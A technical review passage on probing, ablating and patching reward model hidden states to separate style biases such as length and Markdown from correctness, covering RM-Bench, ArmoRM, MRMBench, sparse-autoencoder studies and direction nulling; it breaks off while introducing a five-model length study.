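# Probing and patching reward model hidden states to separate style from content

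## Reward models, their hidden states and three ways to test them

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another language model, the policy, writes responses, and training shifts it towards responses with high scores. In best-of-N sampling, the policy is left unchanged. It writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods can pass quirks in the scores on to the text that users read. For example, if long answers score well because of their length, users will get longer answers.

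Style means features of presentation, such as length, tone and formatting, that can change while the correctness of an answer stays the same. Reward models tend to respond to style as well as correctness. Tests of a model's inputs and outputs can measure how much, but they give little evidence about whether the two signals are separate inside the model. An engineer can remove a separate style signal from a trained reward model without new data or retraining, but if the signal overlaps with the one for correctness, removing it also makes the model worse at judging correctness.

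### From text to a single number

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state. It updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that works on one token at a time. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. In a model that writes text, a large matrix then turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A scalar reward model has a single vector w in place of that matrix. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, which presents a software library for looking inside reward models, writes the score as

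r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token after the final layer, the vector w is the reward head, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds the results. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two reward models that Nadaf examines, w and h have 4,096 entries each. Anything the model has computed about a response, from its length to whether its arithmetic is correct, can affect the score only through this weighted sum.

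The training data are pairs. Each has a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, and the labels come from people or from another AI system. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. In the form that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give, the probability that the chosen response wins is

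P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the dataset. Only the gap appears in this loss, so b cancels, and a score of 4.5 is good or bad only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Why style and correctness arrive together

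The loss depends on which response was chosen, not on why. A training step on one pair moves w along h_c − h_r, the difference between the two hidden states, and the step is larger the more the current scores favour the rejected response. If the chosen response is both more accurate and better laid out, h_c − h_r contains both differences, and w moves towards both. Training also pushes the lower layers to represent any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, since using such a feature lowers the loss.

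Real preference data do contain such pairings. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference collection, the training set of several strong open reward models. When only one response had list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These numbers alone don't show that the annotators chose badly, because a list can be clearer than a paragraph and careful writers may use more lists. But the labels don't let a model distinguish a preference for lists from a preference for the things that tend to come with them.

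The same team then compared reward models with people on rewritten pairs that each exaggerate one feature: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (here, agreeing with what the user suggested) or vagueness. The presence of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices, so the models favour these features much more than human taste would explain. The human sample is small, though, with 100 pairs per feature and three judgements per pair, and it covers only single English questions.

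### Pairs that change one thing

To separate style from content, a researcher needs controlled pairs, either the same answer in two styles or two answers of different correctness in one style. These pairs are hard to make because when a language model rewrites a response to be wordier, it also introduces its own typical phrasing. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have a model exaggerate a feature such as wordiness, then rewrite the result back to a neutral version. They compare these two versions so that both carry traces of rewriting.

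In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a template to create pairs of answers that differ in tone. One states the answer flatly, and the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it, with almost nothing else changed. To vary length, they had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to about 477. These pairs separate style from content less cleanly, because the 300 extra words can add reasoning or mistakes as well as padding.

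The standard test set for this problem is RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The paper opens with a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48 with the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a decorative clause to the end of the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

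The benchmark builds this contrast in bulk, over 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For each prompt it has a correct response and an incorrect one. GPT-4o wrote both in most cases, so the model cannot pick the winner by recognizing a stronger writer. (The harmful answers in the safety part come from a different, uncensored model.) Each response then exists in three versions: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the chat part the correct responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens. Three versions of the right answer against three of the wrong one make nine pairings, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists split by split:

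| Correct response | Wrong response: concise | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has the more elaborate style on the easy split and the plainer style on the hard split, so a reward model that scores elaborate responses higher will be more accurate on easy than on hard. A reward model that scored only content would be about equally accurate on all three splits. In October 2024 the model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard, where chance is 50%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a grader, showed the opposite pattern, with 57.5% on easy and 69.4% on hard, which suggests a bias toward short, plain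 answers. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reported that five open reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters still averaged only 52.5% on the hard split, with a range from 44.6% to 60.0%.

The splits do not perfectly separate style from content. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones, which drops content. In mathematics, the correct responses go from 720 tokens with Markdown to 319 in the concise version, so some of the working is presumably missing. A grader that gives higher scores to responses that show their working would lose points on the hard split even if formatting had no effect on its scores. In the chat part, the detailed wrong answers are longer than the detailed right ones (406 tokens against 351), so even the normal split holds style only roughly constant. RM-Bench is a good measure of how far presentation can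 override correctness, but a weaker measure of the effect of any single feature of style.

### Reading, removing and swapping

The discussion so far has covered only the text that goes into the reward model and the number that comes out. Three kinds of test examine the model's hidden states, and we can use them to answer different questions.

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states from responses with and without the property, fits a direction or a linear classifier that tells the two groups apart, and checks it on new responses. If the probe works, the hidden states contain the information in a simple form, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell from BERT's hidden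 states whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet after that information was erased, BERT predicted words as well as before (94.2% accuracy, against 94.0% before). A word's part of speech was about as easy to read, at 92%, but erasing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property hurt word prediction.

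A good probe can mislead in several ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, that later layers may never use the property, and that a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Probes also sometimes miss information that affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, describes hidden states that changed the model's answer when swapped, even though probes could recover little from them.

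In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden states of the language model Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features. They ranked the features once by how closely they align with a probe for true and false statements, and again by how strongly they affect the model's True or False answer. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features from only the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

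None of these models is a reward model. Reward models are easier to test in one respect, because only w is applied after the last hidden state. Anyone with the weights can check whether the score uses a direction p in that state by computing the dot product w·p.

Ablation tests whether the reward model uses a direction in the hidden state to compute its score. The researcher removes the direction and computes the score again. If removing a style direction shrinks the advantage of verbose answers, the score depended on that direction. Two checks from Elazar and colleagues also apply here. The first is to remove random directions as well, since any damage to a hidden state might change the output. With 4,096 entries, the dot product of w with a random direction of length 1 is typically about 1/64 of the length of w, so removing a single random direction usually changes the score very little,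 and removing a style direction should change it clearly more. The second is to check what else was removed. Erasing a property also erases whatever correlates with it, so removing style may also remove information about correctness.

Activation patching tests where in the network a difference in score between two responses arises. The researcher runs the reward model on both responses, copies the output of one component (say, the attention sublayer of layer 20) from one run into the other, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how far the score moves. In Nadaf's account, copying the worse response's activation into the run on the better one tests whether the component is necessary for the higher score, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to raise the lower one. A variant, zero ablation, replaces the activation with zeros. Patching finds the components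 that carry style when the two responses give the same answer in different styles, and those that carry correctness when one answer is right, the other is wrong and the style is the same. If the two sets of components differ, the model handles style and correctness in different places.

Attribution looks similar but involves no intervention. Because every sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, the final hidden state is a sum, and so is the score:

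r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b

The sum runs over the layers ℓ, and h_embed is the vector that enters the first layer. Nadaf treats the final layer norm, the rescaling step before the head, as part of w here. Each term is one component's share of the score. This share can differ from the effect of changing the component, because the change also alters what later layers compute.

These tests distinguish separate encoding from separate use. A model encodes style and correctness separately if a probe can read each one regardless of the other's value. It uses them separately if someone can remove the effect of style on the score without changing the effect of correctness. The first doesn't guarantee the second. A model might encode style in a readable direction that is orthogonal to w, in which case style doesn't affect the score and there is nothing to fix. It might encode style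 and correctness in orthogonal directions that both contribute to the score, so that enough polish outweighs a factual error. That bias can be removed without affecting the credit for correctness. Or the directions may overlap, so that removing the style direction also removes some of the credit for correctness.

### Finding a direction and nulling it

Most of the experiments on reward models begin with the same simple probe. Take a set of responses that have the property, such as verbose answers, and a matched set that lack it. Average the hidden states of each set, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

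p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / ‖mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻‖

This is the difference-of-means direction. Fein and colleagues compute it from the final-layer hidden state of the last real token, just before the reward head. They chose this method because it had performed best at detecting concepts in an earlier benchmark. With matched pairs, p is also the average difference within pairs, so anything both members of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out. Other average differences remain, so if the verbose answers contain more reasoning on average, p is partly a direction for reasoning.

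Nulling means subtracting from a hidden state its component along p:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

The number p·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component is removed. At α = 0 the hidden state is unchanged, and at α = 1 the component is removed completely. To remove several directions at once, Fein and colleagues first make them orthogonal with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, so that no part is removed twice.

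This direction has a theoretical justification. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. Before nulling, the averages of the verbose and concise sets differ by a multiple of p. Nulling multiplies that difference by 1 − α, so at α = 1 it is zero and the condition holds. EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post from the research group behind that work, states that neutralizing this direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a yes-or-no property.

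The guarantee holds only for the responses used to compute the averages, and verbose answers to another kind of prompt may be displaced in a different direction. It also concerns only averages, while a reward model has to rank responses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for pairwise ranking when the group averages are equal. Suppose that after nulling, all concise answers score 0, while verbose ones score 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but the verbose answer still wins 75% of the comparisons. LEACE takes account of how the entries of the hidden state vary together, and reaches the same guarantee with a smaller average change to the hidden states than plain nulling.

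### Nulling a direction is editing the head

Put the nulled hidden state into the reward formula and rearrange:

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

The left side is the original head applied to an altered hidden state, and the right side is an altered head applied to the original hidden state. The scores are equal for every response, so removing a direction from the last hidden state is equivalent to removing it from w. The new w can be computed once and stored, so the removal adds no computation at run time.

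Methods that look different can therefore be grouped together. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits only the head, replacing w with w − αPw, where P projects onto the space spanned by several directions. With one direction, this is the right-hand side above. BiasReducer also edits only the head. It gets its direction from the covariance between the hidden state and a learned measure of the attribute. With a yes-or-no label in place of that measure, the covariance would point along the difference of means.

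The identity holds only when the head is linear and h is the vector that enters it, after the final layer norm. Nulling the direction before that norm also changes the rescaling. Nulling it in a middle layer can change what later layers compute; for instance, they may copy the same information from other tokens. Ablation at the last hidden state is exact because only the linear head follows it, but for the same reason it can't show how the model arrived at its style signal.

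The same algebra shows what a direction does to a comparison. The score gap between responses A and B is w·(h_A − h_B), and the part of it that comes from p is

(w·p)(p·(h_A − h_B))

Nulling the direction p with strength α subtracts α(w·p)(p·(h_A − h_B)) from the reward gap between the two responses. Here w·p is the head's weight on the direction, and p·(h_A − h_B) is how far the responses differ along it. If either is zero, nulling doesn't change the gap. A probe can separate verbose from concise answers perfectly even when w·p is zero, in which case length has no effect on the score through that direction. A model that penalizes length has a negative w·p for a length direction, so nulling raises its scores for long answers. The same edit can therefore correct a bias of either sign.

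### A two-dimensional example

A two-dimensional example shows what can go right and wrong. Let the style direction be s = (1, 0) and the content direction be c = (0.4, 0.917). Both have length 1, and they overlap, with s·c = 0.4. Let the reward head have weights w = (1, 1) and bias b = 0. A polished wrong answer with plenty of style and no correct content has hidden state h = 2s = (2, 0), while a plain right answer has h = c. The wrong answer scores 2 and the right answer scores 1.317. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 0.683 gives the wrong answer a 66% chance of being preferred.

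Style contributes (w·s)(s·(2s − c)) = 1 × (2 − 0.4) = 1.6 to that gap. Without it, the gap would be −0.917, in favour of the right answer. Nulling s at full strength turns the head into (0, 1) and gives the same gap, since the wrong answer then scores 0 and the right one 0.917. The table also includes a polished right answer, h = 2s + c, and a stronger edit.

| Response | Hidden state | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
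|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Plain, right | (0.4, 0.917) | 1.317 | 0.917 | 0.817 |
| Polished, right | (2.4, 0.917) | 3.317 | 0.917 | 0.317 |

At α = 1 the ranking is correct, and the two right answers tie, as they should if polish counts for nothing. But the plain right answer has lost 0.4 points, even though it had no polish. The edit removed the credit for content that lay along the axis content shares with style. This reduced the head's response to correct content by 30%, from 1.317 to 0.917 per unit. Nulling s therefore changes the effect of content even though, in terms of the earlier distinction, this model encodes the two properties separately. A probe at right angles to c reads style regardless of content, and one at right angles to s reads content regardless of style.

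How much this loss matters depends on what else is in the hidden state. With only two dimensions, a better answer still scores higher than a worse one, but by a smaller margin. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions also affect the score, and they outweigh a weaker content signal more often. Scaling the edited head up to (0, 1.436) would restore content's full credit of 1.317 and still give style none, but this requires knowing the direction of c, which takes responses labeled for correctness. Some erasure methods use labels in this way. SPLINCE, described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erases a property while preserving the covariance between the hidden state and the task label. Plain nulling uses no task labels, so it is easier to apply but can remove content along with style.

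The edit can also be too strong. At α = 1.25 the head becomes (−0.25, 1), so style lowers the score. The polished right answer scores 0.317 and the plain one 0.817, although the two are equally correct. A test that only compared polished wrong answers with plain right ones would miss this, because that gap keeps widening in the desired direction, from 0.917 to 1.317. Pairs with the same correctness but different styles would reveal the problem, as would RM-Bench's easy split. The ranking had already become correct at α = 0.43, less than half of full strength.

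Researchers have chosen quite different strengths. Fein and colleagues keep α at 1 in all but one of their experiments. Liu, Bo and colleagues tuned it on a development set for each of eight reward models and chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, all high enough to make the direction count against a response rather than just remove its effect. Their directions run from good answers to deliberately flawed ones, so the penalty may be intended. For a direction that holds only style, it would be a new bias with the opposite sign. Liu, Miao and colleagues pick, for each attribute, the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. That limits the damage to accuracy on pairs like those in the training data, but the edit can still turn a preference for length into a penalty on it.

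## What probes find in models with labelled quality scores

An ordinary reward model has only one output, so a researcher needs labelled examples to probe it for correctness or verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave their model, ArmoRM, 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network that combines them into one reward. If each name accurately describes what its score measures, anyone can see how much of a reward comes from style.

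### ArmoRM's 19 scores

The team froze a trained reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted 19 linear heads to its last hidden state h, one for each kind of rating in a collection of eight datasets. HelpSteer, which human annotators rated, supplied five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, supplied another five, and the rest cover safety, code and general quality. The team used linear regression to fit each weight vector w_k so that w_k·h came close to the ratings. Each head is therefore a linear probe whose output the model uses.

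Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. To counter this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score r_verb from each head's score r_k, and choose the multiple λ_k so that the rank correlation between the two is zero across UltraFeedback. A gating network then looks at the prompt x and assigns the heads non-negative weights g_k(x) that sum to 1:

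R(x, y) = Σ g_k(x)(r_k − λ_k r_verb)

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of pairwise accuracy, against 83.6 for the reward model it started from.

The gating weights depend on the prompt and not on the response. For any one prompt, then, the reward is still a dot product (leaving out constants):

R = w(x)·h, with w(x) = Σ g_k(x)(w_k − λ_k w_verb)

ArmoRM behaves like a scalar reward model with a different head for each prompt, so the algebra of nulling applies to each prompt separately. Its verbosity correction is weaker than nulling because it only removes the correlation with verbosity over one dataset, UltraFeedback. A corrected head could still favour long answers to mathematics questions if it penalizes them elsewhere. If long answers in UltraFeedback are more often correct, the correction also removes some of the reward for correctness.

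A head's name can also be a poor guide to its role in the combined score. The team's model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, gives the example of a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest coefficient is for code complexity, at 0.199, and the next largest in magnitude is for verbosity, at −0.109. The request contains no code, so either the code complexity head measures something broader than its name or the gating network uses it for another purpose.

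A large coefficient doesn't show that a head decided anything, either. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, point out that gating weights show which prompts a head receives but not how it judges the responses. They multiply the weight by the difference between the head's scores for the chosen and rejected responses:

Δc_k = g_k(x)(r_k(x, y_c) − r_k(x, y_r))

A head that gives both responses the same score contributes nothing to the model's preference between them, whatever the head's weight. The team compared weights with contributions on its own mixture of 20 unlabelled heads, trained on Reddit preferences. A head and the full model preferred the same response in 77.9% of the examples where the head had its largest weights, and in 93.4% of those where it made its largest contributions.

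### Whether the names fit the heads

An informal audit of the released ArmoRM tested its heads one by one on 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, a set of human preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average absolute correlation between two heads was 0.45, and 25 of the 171 pairs of heads correlated above 0.7. However, the audit lists heads for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which are on the model card. It probably misnamed some heads, so only results that don't depend on the names are safe to use.

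The audit then reduced the last-token hidden states to 50 dimensions, which kept 80% of the variance, and trained logistic probes to predict whether each head's score was above its median. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 92%. Each head computes its score as a dot product with the same hidden state, so the head itself is already a perfect linear probe. The accuracies mostly measure how much of each head's direction survived the reduction. Because they would be just as high for a head trained on meaningless ratings, they are not evidence that the model encodes all 19 qualities.

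The weight vectors of the heads are close to orthogonal, although their scores are correlated. Overlap between weight vectors explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations. The covariance of two scores is w_iᵀΣw_j, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, so it depends on how the hidden states vary as well as on the angle between the heads. For example, the heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If the hidden states have two independent entries with variances 9 and 1, each score has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 9 − 1 = 8, so the scores correlate at 0.8. A correctness direction can therefore produce scores that rise and fall with length even when it is orthogonal to a length direction.

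Finally, the audit checked how often each head ranked the preferred response higher. On HH-RLHF, where good answers tend to be better in several ways at once, only one head ranked more than 65% of pairs correctly. The audit then built pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset with the same five ratings as HelpSteer, in which one rating differed by at least two points and the others by at most one. The verbosity head ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly, and the correctness head 64.5% of the correctness pairs. If the audit identified these two heads correctly, ArmoRM measures length far more reliably than correctness. Running the correctness head on the verbosity pairs would show whether length affects its scores, since a head that measures only correctness should pick the longer answer about half the time.

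### How a correctness probe can read verbosity

A small calculation shows why that test matters. Suppose correctness shifts the hidden state by a vector u, and verbosity shifts it by a vector v at right angles to u. If 70% of correct answers are verbose, against 40% of incorrect ones, the difference of means for correctness is

u + (0.7 − 0.4)v = u + 0.3v

Suppose u has length 1 and v has length 4, so that verbosity moves the hidden state further than correctness does. Along this direction, being correct adds 1 to an answer's reading and being verbose adds 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. With the cut-off halfway between the average readings for correct and incorrect answers, the "correctness" probe labels every verbose answer correct and every concise answer incorrect. It accurately labels 70% of the correct answers and 60% of the incorrect ones, or 65% overall if the groups are the same size.

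The probe gets the same 65% on new answers with the same mix of styles, so an ordinary held-out test set doesn't expose the problem. Testing on pairs of a concise right answer and a verbose wrong one does, because the probe gets every pair wrong. Regression and logistic probes can adjust for the correlation between correctness and verbosity, but only if the training data contain enough concise right answers and verbose wrong ones.

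### Six probing tasks for reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced a probing benchmark called MRMBench. Its six tasks are to predict harmlessness, with labels from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the five HelpSteer ratings. The easy version has two classes per task (such as "succinct" and "verbose") and the hard version has three. For each task, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its last hidden state, with 9,829 to 14,735 training responses and about 1,000 test responses. The original reward head is not used, so the accuracy reflects what h contains, regardless of how it is weighted by w.

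The best Llama-based reward model in the published results, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 79.6% on the easy version, against 75.2% for a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively. The individual scores support this for harmlessness, where accuracy ranges from 54.5% to 90.9%, but are weaker evidence for style and correctness. Five reward models of different sizes and families score exactly 90.9% on complexity. Three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity and two exactly 74.5% on correctness, and no model does better on either. We would expect such identical scores if the classifiers gave every response the more common label. The published tables don't include a majority-class baseline, which would show whether this happened.

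The classifiers may also be undertrained, because one pass through the data in batches of 128 makes only about 100 updates, at low learning rates. RM-Mistral-7B scores 72.6% on two-class coherence but only 21.4% on the three-class version, where random guessing would get 33%. The below-chance score probably reflects the classifier more than the hidden states.

MRMBench accuracy tracks how well a reward model works for training a policy. The team trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then used each to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For all six tasks, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on the matching quality. But extra preference data could have raised probe accuracy and win rates separately, which would produce much the same correlations.

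The same team also offers a way to tell which qualities a particular score relies on, which it calls inference-time probing. It groups validation responses by label, computes the centre of each group of hidden states, and measures the distance from a new response's hidden state to every centre. A small distance to the harmlessness centres counts as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. The geometry doesn't support that reading. Let ŵ be the reward head scaled to length 1. The squared distance from h to a centre c splits into two parts:

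‖h − c‖² = (ŵ·(h − c))² + ‖the part of h − c at right angles to w‖²

Only the first part can affect the score. The second covers all the remaining dimensions, and an 8-billion-parameter model has thousands of them. A response can lie close to a centre because its topic is similar. In the team's example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies near the harmlessness centres. Those centres come from a dataset of safety questions, while the other five sets come from HelpSteer.

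Distance may work better as a warning that a response is unfamiliar. During PPO training, Wang, Huo and colleagues dropped responses far from every centre. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.4% with no filter and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random. The random control is good, but the win rates come from a single run.

### Directions learned without labels

All of these probes start from a human list of qualities. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled hidden states, and people work out afterwards what each direction responds to. An encoder turns a hidden state z into a long list of feature activations f, almost all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds z from that list:

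f = ReLU(W_e z + b_e), ẑ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term is the error in rebuilding z and the second keeps the activations few and small. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as bold text or a false statement, even if a difference of means would blend several.

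In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a dictionary to build a small reward model on top of an ordinary language model. They run good and bad answers through Gemma-2-9B-it, count how often each feature is active in each group, and keep the 128 features most skewed towards good answers and the 128 most skewed towards bad ones. They take the dot product of the hidden state with each of these 256 feature directions and train a small network on the results, using 1,000 preference pairs. The reward model ranks 93.6% of test pairs correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 94.4% on a safety dataset.

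Gemma had never been trained as a reward model, so much of the information a reward model needs is present in the hidden states before any preference training. In the team's control, 256 random directions reached 90.7% and 93.0% accuracy. Most of the accuracy comes from using enough directions in the hidden state, and the selected features add only 1.4 to 2.9 points on the three datasets tested. A high score is therefore weak evidence that those features are the ones that matter.

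The selection also keeps any feature that is more common in good answers than in bad ones, or the reverse, whatever the reason. The extended version of *SparseRM* (2025) lists the top ten features for TruthfulQA. Four concern whether a statement is correct. Others respond to summarizing statements or to joking, which are closer to style.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the dictionary inside the reward model. Their model, SARM, removes the upper half of a Llama model, encodes the last token's hidden state into features, and adds up the feature activations, each multiplied by a learned weight. Anyone can look up these weights. A feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming has +0.00080. The second feature represents a topic. It is active on boxed final answers, but nothing suggests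 that it separates right answers from wrong ones. SARM's largest version scores 73.6 on the newer RewardBench 2, against 68.4 with a randomly initialized encoder of the same size, so the learned dictionary helps. Zhang and colleagues focus on safety, as does *SAFER* (2025), which looks for safety features in an existing reward model.

### Separating Markdown from content

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the sparse-autoencoder study closest to the question of style versus correctness, *SteerRM*. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, then strip out the formatting without changing a word. They measured how much more active each feature was on the Markdown version and preferred features with large, consistent differences across pairs. Then they set the ten top-ranked features to zero while the reward model scored new responses.

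Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split rose by 7.3 points on average. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy split, where formatting used to help the right answer, and by 1.0 on the normal split. Removing a style signal that is mostly separate from content should produce this pattern. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the hard split rose from 47.3% to only 56.5%, so a large part of the bias remained.

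The edit also replaces the original hidden states with the autoencoder's imperfect copies, which could change scores even with no feature removed. The copies don't seem to be responsible for the gain, because with 100 pairs instead of 500, the method chose six of the same ten features and hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Some of the four features that differ seem to account for most of the gain.

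Sun and colleagues report that most formatting features are in layers 1 to 3, and conclude that the model encodes formatting early. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, because their autoencoders were trained on the original Llama model and reconstructed the reward model's later hidden states poorly. Formatting may be just as readable in the layers after 9.

They also argue that a sparse dictionary is necessary. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states at each edited layer, overall accuracy dropped to between 47.6% and 59.5%, which they attribute to overlap between formatting and content. Unlike nulling, however, this method subtracts the same vector d from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting to remove. At the last hidden state, that would lower both scores by w·d and leave every ranking unchanged. In earlier layers,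 it shifts plain responses to hidden states that may never have occurred in training. Skywork's accuracy of 20.8% on the easy split and 81.5% on the hard one fits that explanation, since it shows a strong preference for plain text. The experiment doesn't test a projection that removes only the formatting present in each response.

The method may extend to other kinds of style. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy on 200 mathematics and code pairs from 65.5% to 61.0%. Removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a difference of about ten pairs.

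### Readable features and used features

Removing an interpretable feature also tests whether it affects decisions. Wang, Mu and colleagues did this for SARM. They took the examples on which each feature ranked highest, removed the feature, and found that the preferred response changed in 0.66% of cases on one dataset and 1.40% on another. A feature can therefore have a clear description and a visible weight but almost never decide a comparison. SARM's features could still matter as a group, since the score adds up many small contributions and several features may carry the same information. In SteerRM, removing ten formatting features together had a clear effect.

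A feature's importance also depends on the reward model. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they found in Skywork and removed them from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM. Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Both models come from the Llama family and represent Markdown in similar features, but Tulu lost much more of its ability to judge content than Skywork did, so inspecting the features in one model would not have predicted the damage in the other.

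The studies differ in how well they guard against such surprises:

| Study | Pairs that isolate one property | Random control | Test on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues | None | None | RewardBench, for the mixed reward only |
| Informal audit of ArmoRM | HelpSteer2 pairs that differ mainly in one rating | None | RewardBench and HelpSteer2 |
| MRMBench, Wang, Huo and colleagues | None | Random dropping in PPO, none for the probes | Policy tests only |
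| SparseRM, Liu, Li and colleagues | None | Random directions | Answers the policy wrote during training |
| SARM, Zhang and colleagues | None | Randomly initialized encoder | Features from RM-Bench, tested on RewardBench 2 |
| SteerRM, Sun and colleagues | Markdown and plain text with the same words | None in the main comparison | Features from synthetic pairs, tested on RM-Bench |

None of them reports probes trained on shuffled labels. Any accuracy a probe reaches on randomly assigned labels comes from the mix of classes or from overfitting. For MRMBench, this control would take one more training run per task and would show whether the 90.9% accuracy on complexity is higher than the share of the larger class.

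## Removing a length direction from five reward models

Length is harder to separate from correctness than formatting is, because a longer answer needs more words, which usually add content, while removing Markdown can leave every word in place. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fein and colleagues presented a direct test in which they nulled a single length direction in five reward models and measured whether the models could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

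### The five models

Three of the five models come from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. Human annotators fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, while language models and earlier reward models filtered the rest. Fein and colleagues tested the versions built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they call Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Since the three share their training data, differences between them probably come from the base models.

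The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). They trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 350,000 pairs. GPT-4o had judged 270,000 of these, and the other 80,000 came from an earlier Skywork collection.

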